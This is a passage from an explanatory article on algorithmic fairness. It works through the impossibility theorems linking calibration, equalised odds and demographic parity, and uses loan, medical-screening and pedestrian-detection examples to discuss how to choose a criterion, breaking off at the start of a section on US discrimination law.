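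Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. Suppose 60% of people repay in each of two groups. In the first group, half the people have a score of 90% and half have a score of 30%. People in the second group have little credit history, so they all get 60%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but borrowers who repay have an average score of 75% in the first group and 60% in the second, which violates the condition that these averages be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show only that some score satisfies all three conditions when base rates are equal, and their example gives everyone the same score.

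The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a neural network, a scorecard and a loan officer, and to models that use group membership as an input. More data help only if they make the prediction nearly perfect. However, the base rates depend on the chosen target, so a better target can change the size of the conflict. For example, if a care programme replaces cost with a measure of illness, the groups' base rates may move closer together or further apart.

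### Demographic parity against the other two

Equalised odds fixes the lender's approval rate for good borrowers, *a*₁, and for defaulters, *a*₀, at the same values in both groups. A group's overall approval rate is then

*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀,

and the difference between the groups is

(*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ)(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If base rates differ, *a*₁ must equal *a*₀, so good borrowers and defaulters must have the same chance of a loan. The lottery that equalised error rates in the loan example had *a*₁ = 84.4% and *a*₀ = 37.5%, so the approval rates (75% and 61%) had to differ by 0.3 × 46.9 ≈ 14 percentage points.

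Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this result by studying only these two criteria, without calibration. Their hypothetical bank has 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom do. A model that selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not in each group satisfies both criteria, but does no better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues note that parity is popular in legal frameworks because it needs no data on true outcomes. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on it, but calculating base rates requires that same data.

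Smola and Smola show how far a lender has to depart from the two criteria if it wants its decisions to be informative. Let *ε* be the gap in approval rates between the groups and *ρ* the larger of the gaps in the two error rates. Then in each group

*ε* + *ρ* ≥ |*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ| × |*a*₁ − *a*₀|.

If the base rates differ by 30 percentage points and the lender wants to approve good borrowers 50 points more often than defaulters, *ε* and *ρ* must add up to at least 15 points. The lender can choose how to divide those points between unequal approval rates and unequal error rates.

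The conflict between parity and sufficiency has no exceptions. Let *q* be a group's approval rate, *v* the repayment rate among the approved, and *u* the share of the refused who would have repaid. Everybody is either approved or refused, so

*p* = *qv* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

If *q*, *v* and *u* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. When the lender approves 60 people from each group, the base rates are 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8 for A and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 for B. Because the approval rates are equal, the difference in base rates appears as differences in *v* and *u*.

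Even perfect information would not remove the conflict. Chhun and colleagues describe a version of the same example in which the lender knows exactly who would repay. To approve 60 people in each group, it has to turn away 20 good borrowers in A and lend to 10 people in B who will default. The repayment rate among those approved is then 100% in A and 83% in B.

A lender can nevertheless appear to satisfy both criteria, because it does not see *u*. Suppose it approves 20 people in each group, all from the top band. Both approval rates are 20%, and 90% of approved borrowers in each group repay. Of the people it refuses, 77.5% in A and 40% in B would have repaid. An audit of only approval rates and repayment rates on approved loans would find no difference between the groups.

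### Nearly equal instead of equal

The proofs so far assume that a criterion either holds exactly or fails. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. They do not calculate how imperfect the predictions or how unequal the base rates could be under a realistic tolerance.

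Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, replace exact equality with a margin of a few percentage points. Suppose a better score lets the lender approve 72 good borrowers and 2 defaulters in A, and 45 good borrowers and 3 defaulters in B. Both miss rates are 10%. The false positive rates are 10% and 6%, and the predictive values 97% and 94%. Everything is within 5 points, despite a 30-point difference in base rates. (The refused are not: 31% of them would have repaid in A and 10% in B. Bell and colleagues compare predictive values only for the selected.)

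They measure how much room there is by counting the combinations of rates that fit within a margin. If the third criterion is equal accuracy instead of equal predictive value, there is an exact formula. With a margin *γ* and a difference *d* between the base rates, the allowed share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates is

4*γ*/*d* − 4*γ*²/*d*².

For a 5-point margin and a 30-point difference, the formula gives 56%. No such formula is available when predictive value is the third criterion, so the team counted solutions on a grid. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a 10-point margin. With a 5-point margin, there were plenty of solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

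These counts make the problem look easier than it is. The 56% includes systems that are wrong about half of the good borrowers and half of the defaulters in both groups, which is no better than tossing a coin. The formula also does not account for whether the available data could produce a given pair of rates. No rule based on the three-band score can produce the example with 72 and 45 good borrowers, because a tenth of borrowers default even in the best band.

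The tests on real data have a similar weakness. Bell and colleagues searched five datasets for a set of people, 30% of them wrongly selected, that met the tolerances for all three measures. The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a suitable selection exists but not that a model could find it in advance. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where men's and women's rates differed by 3.3 percentage points, a solution existed for any number of people selected. No solution existed for a Ukrainian language exam, although the rates differed by only 6.4 points. For early diabetes in Bangladesh, where the rates differed by 45 points, solutions existed only when 5–10% of patients were selected.

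Short lists make the criteria easier to meet partly because almost everyone is refused. A lender that approves one applicant in twenty usually refuses nearly all the good borrowers and nearly all the defaulters in both groups, so the error rates cannot differ by much. The tolerance then hides the disparity that matters to the few who might get a loan. Approving 2% of good borrowers in one group and 6% in the other meets a 5-percentage-point tolerance, even though good borrowers in the second group are three times as likely to be approved.

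### Unfairness as a budget

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, also treat fairness as a matter of degree, but calculate how much unfairness is left instead of asking whether it fits within a margin. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. It may be wrong within each group. With a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A | repays) − P(A | defaults)].

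MSE is the score's mean squared error. Imbalance adds up the gaps between A and B in the average scores of good borrowers and of defaulters. Miscalibration adds up the gaps between A and B in the repayment rates of people with the same score. Each gap's weight depends on how many people it concerns and how evenly they are split between the groups.

The three-band score has a mean squared error of 0.145. Group A contains 62% of the good borrowers and 29% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.33. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget, is therefore 0.145 × 0.33 = 0.048. Because the score is calibrated within groups, the imbalance terms account for the whole budget. The gap between the two groups' good borrowers, 0.86 − 0.644 = 0.216, has a weight of 0.154 and contributes 0.033. The gap between their defaulters, 0.204, has a weight of 0.071 and contributes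 the other 0.015.

Miscalibration and imbalance can both be zero only if the budget is zero, which requires a perfect score or equal base rates. This proves Kleinberg's theorem. The identity also implies that if a developer fixes a violation of one criterion without making the score more accurate, the unfairness moves to another criterion. In experiments on the COMPAS data, standard fairness tools tended to shift unfairness in this way, and they also enlarged the budget by making the score less accurate.

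A smaller error means a smaller budget, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. But individual parts of the budget can grow even as the total shrinks. Suppose the lender learns to predict repayment perfectly in group A and learns nothing new about B. The budget falls from 0.048 to 0.029, but A's good borrowers now score 1 instead of 0.86, so their lead over B's good borrowers grows from 21.6 to 35.6 points. The scores of A's defaulters fall to zero, below those of B's defaulters, and that gap enters the sum with a minus sign. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum but not for the people concerned, and Elzayn and Goldin themselves note that the identity does not make such offsets acceptable.

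They also drop the assumption that the outcome is yes or no. Suppose borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with every share equally likely, and the lender knows only whether each borrower will repay more than half. It gives those who will a score of 75%, their average repayment, and the others a score of 25%. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and group B makes up the rest. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid. The score is calibrated because people with the same score repay the same average share in both groups, and it is balanced because people who repay the same share have the same score. Both criteria hold even though the score is imperfect and group A repays 70% on average while group B repays 30%.

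This works because the score jumps from 25% for a borrower who will repay 49% to 75% for one who will repay 51%. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if average scores never differ by more than the outcomes do and one group's share of borrowers never falls as the percentage repaid goes up. The example is contrived, but it shows that the impossibility theorem need not apply to predictions of amounts, such as the size of an insurance claim or a hospital bill.

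### A calibrated score with equal-error decisions

Kleinberg's conditions all apply to the score, and Chouldechova's to the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead requires the score to be calibrated and the decision based on it to have equal error rates across groups, with the same cut-off for everyone.

The lottery from the loan example shows how this can work. It approves 84.4% of good borrowers and 37.5% of defaulters in each group. Each person then gets a new score equal to the repayment rate among people in the same group who received the same decision.

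| New score | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% |
| Group B | 69% | 20% |

These scores are calibrated within groups by construction. A lender that approves everyone who scores above 60% will make exactly the same decisions as the lottery without using group membership, so the error rates will be equal too. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that such a score exists whenever, in both groups, the repayment rate is at least the cut-off among approved applicants and would have been below it among refused applicants.

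Both earlier theorems still hold. The average score of good borrowers is still higher in A, 84% against 62%, and approved applicants still have a 90% chance of repaying in A and 69% in B. The method also discards information. Five people from A's top band lose the lottery, and their score falls from 90% to 50% even though nothing in their records has changed. Calibration doesn't prevent this because it only constrains averages. Reich and Vijaykumar's full procedure keeps the new scores as close to the originals as possible, but it still has to randomise some of them.

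A solution does not always exist. The lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment would reject everyone in B, because their highest new score is 69%. Another lottery would not help. For B's approved borrowers to repay 80% of the time, the lender must approve good borrowers at four times the rate of defaulters. With this score, its highest possible ratio in A is 90% to 40%, or 2.25. The lender would need more informative data about A's applicants to treat B's fairly in this sense.

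Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on a US survey, predicting whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. At a cut-off of about 90%, the original model approved 79.5% of good payers with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method brought both rates to 72.7% and kept the scores calibrated, but slightly reduced the lender's accuracy. It equalised approval rates only for good payers. The rates for people who would not pay were 29.9% and 33.9%, so the result meets a weaker criterion than full equalised odds.

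### People who respond to the rule

The results above all take the base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead model people as choosing how to behave once they know how the system will treat them. The base rates then depend partly on the system, so its designer can try to make them equal.

In their procedure, the designer first equalises the error rates, using randomisation where necessary, and then changes the stakes, meaning the reward or penalty that follows from a decision, until both groups behave alike. Suppose an agency pays $1,000 to anyone it classifies as having followed a rule, which includes 80% of those who did and 30% of those who did not. Following the rule raises a person's chance of payment by 50 percentage points, which is worth $500. If 80% of group A can comply for less than $500, but only 50% of group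 B can, the base rates are 80% and 50%.

Now suppose 80% of B's members could follow the rule for less than $700. If the agency offers B's members $1,400, following the rule is worth $700 to them, so 80% of them do. The two groups now have equal base rates and error rates, so their predictive values must be equal too. In both groups, 91% of the people the agency pays have followed the rule.

The theorem still holds, because it makes an exception for equal base rates and the agency has made the base rates equal. But the same decision now brings $1,000 to one person and $1,400 to another because of their group. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income, and do not recommend it in general. They prove that the agency can equalise the stakes too in some circumstances, but not all.

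How much a reward helps depends on whether people can change the outcome. A reward may persuade more people to file honest tax returns, but it cannot change whether a patient already has cancer at the time of a scan. It will also do little to keep a borrower who loses a job from defaulting.

### Longer lists of criteria

Smola and Smola consider any finite list of criteria an auditor might choose, not just the three that conflict. They prove, in a theorem named after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", that a system can pass every test on such a list and still fail one that is not on it. This can happen whenever the two groups' data differ in any way, even if their base rates are equal.

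The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction, and a system passes if the arrow has no component in that direction. With finitely many criteria, the arrow can be at right angles to every direction checked and still have nonzero length. A test along the arrow itself would then detect the difference. For example, two groups can have the same average income even though many more people in one group earn below $20,000. Comparing how many people in each group earn below that amount would reveal a difference that the averages miss.

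An infinite list of tests can avoid this problem, but it brings back the original conflict. A score satisfies demographic parity if approval rates are equal across groups at every possible cut-off, and equalised odds if error rates are. When base rates differ between groups, no score can satisfy both criteria and still carry information about who will repay.

The theorem is less of a problem for ordinary audits than it sounds, because Smola and Smola count any remaining difference between the groups' data as unfairness, even one that nobody would object to, such as one group preferring a different brand of phone. They also note that a limited class of criteria needs only a limited number of tests. For example, if an auditor cares about every weighted sum of ten features, ten tests are enough. Someone first has to decide which differences matter for the decision being audited.

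## Choosing a criterion for a given decision

When base rates differ between groups, a lender or hospital has to choose which fairness criterion suits its decision. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have defended each of the main criteria, and some argue that no rate needs to be equal. They disagree partly about values, but much of the remaining disagreement arises because they have different decisions in mind.

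### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay get the same answer, whatever group they belong to. The threshold depends on what each result is worth. If *p* is an applicant's chance of repaying, the lender should approve the loan when

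*p* ≥ (*c*₀ + *b*₀) / (*c*₀ + *b*₀ + *c*₁ + *b*₁).

For someone who would default, *c*₀ is the cost of approving them and *b*₀ the benefit of refusing them. For someone who would repay, *c*₁ is the cost of refusing them and *b*₁ the benefit of approving them. With the first section's figures ($2,000 lost on a default, $500 earned on a repaid loan), the threshold is again 80%.

Equalising error rates usually means giving up the single threshold. In the three-band example, the lender brought the two groups' error rates close together by approving B's middle band and refusing A's, although everyone in both bands had a 60% chance of repaying. The 40 extra loans lose the lender an average of $500 each, and 16 of the borrowers default, which leaves them with fees and a damaged credit record. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most of a loan's benefits and harms fall on borrowers and their communities.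 If errors harm everyone about equally, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each group.

Accurate risk estimates may require using a protected attribute such as sex. In Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some men the judge released.

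### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked eleven criteria against an imaginary algorithm that he considers perfectly fair. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a random draw then sends each person to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Chance might fill the rooms like this:

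| Room | People | Label on their coins | Prediction | Coins that land heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 75% | Heads | 9 |
| A | 8 | 12.5% | Tails | 1 |
| B | 10 | 60% | Heads | 6 |
| B | 10 | 40% | Tails | 4 |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of the people in room A and 50% in room B. Its false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, its miss rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and its positive predictive value is 75% in A and 60% in B. Of the eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Because the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one piece of information that matters, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness.

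Unlike a randomly assigned room, race affects people's lives and therefore the information a lender has about them. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires a given criterion. A response summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that point but argues that his reasoning doesn't extend to most automated decision systems in use today, some of which may still have to meet the other criteria.

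These positions are compatible. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, though he allows that they may be evidence of it. But in real lending, unlike in his example, borrowers' chances of repaying are not assigned at random, and they are harder to estimate for some groups than for others.

### How a calibrated score can discriminate

A lender can satisfy calibration and still discriminate by deliberately ignoring useful information. Suppose applicants with strong financial records repay 95% of the time and those with weak records 55%. In the north of a city, 90% of applicants in each group have strong records, and in the south 50% do. A lender that looks only at the neighbourhood gives everyone in the north a score of 91% and everyone in the south 75%. These scores are calibrated within both groups.

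If 80% of group A's applicants live in the north and 80% of group B's live in the south, a lender that judges applicants only by region, with an 80% threshold, approves 80% of A and 20% of B. If it used individual records instead, it would approve 82% of A and 58% of B. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise this problem themselves and compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. They add that an inexperienced developer can cause the same harm by overlooking important inputs.

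They answer that the goal was always the best available estimate of each person's risk, which will normally be calibrated as a by-product, and that the redlining lender has not tried to produce one. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes the auditor's job harder, because scores and repayment records alone will not reveal the problem. The auditor also has to find out what information the lender could have used. Comparing miss rates would at least suggest a problem, because the neighbourhood rule refuses 17% of the good borrowers in A and 77% of those in B.

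Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a credit score is calibrated by race, so that 60% of people who score 60% repay in both racial groups, A and B. Within B, however, the rate is 72% for women and 48% for men, so a woman in B is a safer borrower than her score suggests. Dividing the same people by age or occupation would produce other rates. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong are themselves a possible group.

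An auditor can respond by checking more groups, as far as the sample size allows. That makes the score more informative, but it doesn't explain why calibration by race should settle what a particular woman's score means. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further and rejects calibration as a requirement, arguing that in ordinary hiring people do not regard a lack of it as unfair bias.

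### Equal error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro, the computer scientists who proposed equalised odds in 2016, defended it partly because it gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. When a score predicts poorly for a group, a single threshold can leave many of the group's good borrowers without loans. Equalised odds shifts the burden of poor prediction to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in every group.

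The legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration is ill-suited to measuring fairness, because it concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, while fairness usually concerns how the lender acts. She looks instead at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. When the lender in the three-band example approves only the top band, this ratio is 40% to 10% in A and 4% to 64% in B, so the lender errs towards approval in one group and towards refusal in the other.

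Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. The ratios also differ in Hedden's rooms, at 3 in A and 1 in B. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, which might use race to decide how much weight to give other inputs. Supporters of a single threshold should welcome that, since *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness (2019)* proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier departs less from their rule.

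In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates don't give anyone grounds for complaint. He imagines a teacher who grades essays from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, a fifth of the Bs the teacher gives are mistakes.

| | Essays that deserve an A | Bs given | Bs given by mistake | Share of A essays that get a B |
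|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A essay and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but in Long's view he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his essay the same way there. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, so that 3 of its 12 Bs were mistakes, Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2, even though the error rate there would still be higher, at 40% against 15%.

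The error rates differ between the sections because more of the A essays in Section 2 look borderline. If the teacher were equally likely to misjudge any essay that deserved an A, the rates would be the same. Long is right if the borderline essays really are closer to a B. But they might look borderline only because Section 2 had to write by hand and the teacher struggled to read the handwriting. Filbert would then have a reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where his essay would have been typed and might well have got its A.

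Thin credit files, which Blattner and Nelson found to be more common among minority mortgage applicants, make good borrowers harder to identify in the same way. A good borrower with a thin file could reasonably prefer to belong to a group whose members have longer files. Patty and Penn (2023) formalize this idea in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They prove that, under certain conditions, equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which in economics means that nobody would prefer someone else's treatment. The dispute between Long and his opponents therefore depends partly on why one group's good borrowers look riskier. If the cause is poor information, the best remedy is better information, and equal error rates are at most a substitute until the lender has it.

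### Equal approval rates when the records are unjust

Both approaches accept the recorded outcomes without correcting for how they arose. Suppose group B has defaulted more often only because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest. A calibrated score carries that injustice into each new decision, and so does equalised odds, because it uses the recorded defaults to determine who should have got a loan. Chhun and colleagues explain that demographic parity suits people who see such differences as a product of history and not of the groups themselves. It does not use the recorded outcomes, so faults in them cannot affect it.

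It also ignores everything else about the applicants. A lender could satisfy it by approving a random half of the applicants in each group. Someone whose finances an earlier lender has damaged may be unable to repay, in which case a new loan would only add a second default.

This objection succeeds or fails depending on whether the records are wrong or accurately describe the results of injustice. If 20% of people in each of two groups, A and B, have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in A and 50% of those in B, the records will show rates of 16% and 10%. Offering blood tests to equal shares of both groups then matches the true rates better than following the records. When the records are accurate, equal rates still make sense for something that helps people whatever their risk, such as free financial advice, but they are much harder to defend for a loan that may leave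 the borrower worse off.

Hedden suggests correcting unjust conditions directly and leaving the algorithm alone. Similarly, he says, a city worried about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers can keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. This suggestion is less useful to a bank, which cannot change the tax system, and to an applicant who needs a loan before someone else changes it.

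### Treating similar people alike

Equal rates for groups do not guarantee decent treatment for anyone in particular. A lender could equalise its approval rates by refusing the best applicants in B and approving the worst. Dwork and colleagues proposed a criterion for individuals in 2012. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how much two applicants differ in the respects that matter, and let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the lender approves applicant *x*. For every pair of applicants,

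|*P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

A sharp threshold violates this, because applicants with repayment chances of 79.9% and 80.1% are almost identical but get opposite decisions. If *d* is five times the difference in repayment chances, the probability of approval must rise from 0 to 1 over at least 20 percentage points, and the lender has to decide the cases in between by lottery.

The harder problem is to define *d*. Suppose one applicant has six years of credit-card payments, while a second has one year of card payments and five years of rent paid on time. Whether they are similar depends on whether rent counts. Chhun and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of similarity always exists, especially when similarity involves protected attributes, so they concentrate on group criteria. A defender of Dwork's approach can reply that group criteria also rely on judgements about who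 is similar. Equalised odds treats people as alike if they have the same outcome, and a single threshold treats them as alike if they have the same estimated risk.

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This is more demanding than an audit that changes one word in a prompt, because a person of a different race might also have had different schooling and income. If pay discrimination costs members of B $5,000 a year, a member of B who earns $40,000 should get the same score as an otherwise identical member of A who earns $45,000.

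*Fairness and Machine Fairness* notes that a prediction fails this test if any variable is sensitive to the protected attribute. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto describe a milder version that holds people's own choices fixed. In their example, a student's age influences their major, the major determines their maths course, and the course affects their physics grade. Grades differ by age, but changing a student's age while keeping the major fixed does not change the grade.

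Whether that difference is harmless depends on how free the choice of major was, and no dataset can settle this. A lender also faces a practical difficulty, because the borrower in B has to repay the loan out of $40,000, whatever they would have earned in a fairer world.

### Comparing benefits and harms directly

In a later version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should estimate the consequences of each possible policy and choose the best one, without requiring any rate to be equal across groups. They consider a college that wants well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that, for aims like these, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another the college could choose. One prominent criterion would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever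 their qualifications.

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximum profit, so they reflect the interests of the lender and not those of disadvantaged groups. This criticism also applies to many uses of a single threshold. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

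The 80% threshold in the loan example has exactly this fault, since it counts only the lender's gains and losses. Suppose a repaid loan is worth $5,000 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower $4,000. Lending to someone with a 60% chance of repaying then gives the borrower an average gain of

0.6 × 5,000 − 0.4 × 4,000 = $1,400,

and costs the lender $500. If both sides count equally, the right threshold is about 52%. Someone would have to cover the lender's losses on the extra loans, perhaps through a government guarantee.

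This reasoning applies equally to the middle bands of A and B, so it supports a lower threshold for everyone. It supports a lower threshold for B alone only if a loan does more good in B, for example because B's members have nowhere else to borrow, or if there is not enough money for both. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept exceptions of this kind.

One obvious worry is that whoever chooses the dollar figures controls the answer. Some harms are also hard to express in dollars. Long points out that detaining someone needlessly before trial arguably violates their rights, and that philosophers have no settled way to weigh the risk of a rights violation against a gain in welfare. But a lender that avoids explicit figures still makes the comparison implicitly. If it approves everyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold *t*, it acts as if a default were *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as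 a repaid loan is good. A lender that uses 80% for group A and 60% for group B therefore treats a default as 4 times as bad as a repaid loan is good in A, but only 1.5 times in B, perhaps without realizing it.

### Facts that narrow the choice

Several of these disputes depend on facts about the decision that an organisation can investigate before it takes a side.

| Question | Diabetes screening | Consumer loan | Pedestrian detection |
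|---|---|---|---|
| Are the recorded outcomes accurate? | Not if doctors miss more cases in some groups | Incomplete, because refused applicants have no outcome | Mostly, because people can check the images |
| Who suffers from a false negative? | The sick patient | The good borrower | The pedestrian |
| Who suffers from a false positive? | The healthy patient | The lender and the borrower | Passengers and the cars behind |
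| Does helping one person use up another's place? | Rarely | Sometimes | No |

If the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group, calibration and equal error rates both measure the system against faulty data, so the developer should fix the target variable before choosing between them. A single threshold is easiest to defend when the same person would bear the harm from either a false positive or a false negative. When places are scarce, the organisation also has to decide whose need comes first, and an accurate score is not enough to settle that.

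### A screening test

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a blood test for diabetes as an example of a decision whose aims people broadly agree on. The test is cheap enough to offer to everyone who would benefit, and the patient bears both the inconvenience of a needless test and the harm of a missed disease. If finding a case early is worth 50 times the inconvenience of a test, everyone with a risk above 2% should be tested.

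Now suppose diabetes is more common in group B. More of B's healthy members will also have a risk above 2%, so its false positive rate will be higher. The hospital could equalise the rates by raising B's threshold to 3%. But a person in B with a 2.5% risk would go untested while someone in A with the same risk got the test, so the group with more disease would be less likely to have it found. A single threshold is clearly better here if the risk estimates are right for both groups. The hospital can check the estimates by testing a random sample from each group, which also finds cases that doctors have missed.

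A nurse-led care programme with 100 places is a harder case. Long describes a situation in which fairness requires equal error rates. If 50 men and 100 women all qualify for a trip with 120 places, and the organisers know exactly who qualifies, a fair lottery gives each person the same 20% chance of missing out. A hospital could also use a lottery if it knew for certain which patients would benefit equally from the programme.

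In practice, a provider has only uncertain scores, so it should rank patients by how much they can expect to gain. If it has places for 100 patients, the scores may be too imprecise to separate the 95th patient from the 105th. A lottery among the patients near the cut-off would then reduce the expected benefit only slightly and would avoid ranking them by noise.

### A loan

Chhun and colleagues suggest that financial firms choose a criterion by asking three questions.

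1. Does the law require equal approval rates? They find no such requirement for finance in France or the EU.
2. Do the groups differ substantially in risk? If so, demographic parity is a poor fit, and the choice is between equalised odds and sufficiency.
3. Does the firm care more that the people it approves repay, or that people who would repay get approved? Sufficiency serves the first aim, which is prudence, and equalised odds the second, which is inclusion.

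They favour sufficiency when the difference in risk reflects factors that the firm may legitimately consider, and equalised odds when it mainly reflects past bias. They find no scientific basis for a universal limit on the size of a gap, and advise firms to consider each gap's size, statistical certainty and practical effects.

This advice is useful, but a firm could misapply it. Equalised odds compares people with the same outcome, and it can lead to different treatment for people with the same risk, as in the three-band example. Chhun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but at one point they write, incorrectly, that equalised odds treats people with the same actual risk comparably.

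The other risk is to apply sufficiency only to decisions. A lender could approve the top two bands in A and only the top band in B. Its approved borrowers would repay at similar rates, 87% in A and 90% in B, so an auditor who compared only those rates might be satisfied. But the lender would be refusing second-band applicants in B whom it would have approved in A. A firm that chooses sufficiency should therefore require a calibrated score and apply the same threshold to everyone.

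For an ordinary consumer loan, that combination is a sound starting point, because a default harms the borrower as well as the lender. In the three-band example, however, the lender still refuses 64% of B's good borrowers. A lender should estimate its own figure and look for information that would identify more of these borrowers, such as rent payment records. If it also wants to lend more to B, it can offer smaller first loans to anyone just below the threshold. Separate thresholds are easiest to justify when a wrongful refusal does more harm in one group than in the other, but the law may prohibit them even then.

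### A pedestrian detector

A detector should find every pedestrian, so every pedestrian is an actual positive and the base rate is 100% in every group. This greatly simplifies the three families of criteria.

- Demographic parity requires the system to detect the same share of each group, which means equal miss rates.
- Equalised odds also requires equal miss rates. Equal false positive rates add nothing, because no group contains any negatives.
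- Sufficiency holds automatically. Everyone in each group is a person, whether or not the system detected them.

False detections belong to no group, so a designer who achieves equal miss rates satisfies all three criteria and avoids the conflict between them that lenders face.

The conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates can return when the car's software predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A pedestrian who stays on the pavement then counts as a negative case and belongs to a group, such as children or adults. If children run out more often than adults, calibrated predictions with a single threshold will tend to make the car brake needlessly more often for children. But hardly anyone would call this unfair to children, because the needless braking affects the passengers and the people in the cars behind.

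The trade-off in detection is between missed pedestrians, needless braking and financial cost. The hypothetical figures below cover a distance over which the cars must brake for 1,000 adults and 100 children.

| Design | Adults missed | Children missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 20 (2%) | 6 (6%) | 100 times |
| Less sensitive to tall figures | 60 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 60 times |
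| More sensitive to all figures | 15 (1.5%) | 3 (3%) | 400 times |
| Sharper, more expensive camera | 10 (1%) | 2 (2%) | 100 times |

The second design is the only one with equal miss rates, and it is the worst for pedestrians. It misses 40 more adults than the original and no fewer children. Equal miss rates are therefore a poor target by themselves, although a gap between groups can show engineers where to look for improvements.

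If the original system is made more sensitive, it misses eight fewer people but brakes needlessly 300 more times. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than 37.5 times as bad as a needless stop, which is plausible at city speeds but less certain on a fast road with traffic close behind. The sharper camera is better than the original for both groups without any extra braking, so the only argument against it is its price. A carmaker that rejects it because of its price can still make its cars drive more slowly near schools, which makes trips a little longer but gives the system more time to detect a child.

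## What the law requires and forbids

The law may forbid the obvious way for a lender to meet its chosen fairness criterion. US discrimination law covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the two can conflict. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. A lender can face a disparate-impact claim over a gap between groups and a disparate-treatment claim over how it closed that gap.

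### How the two rules collide

A disparate-impact case has three steps. The claimant first shows that a lender's neutral practice harms one group more than others. The lender can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well.

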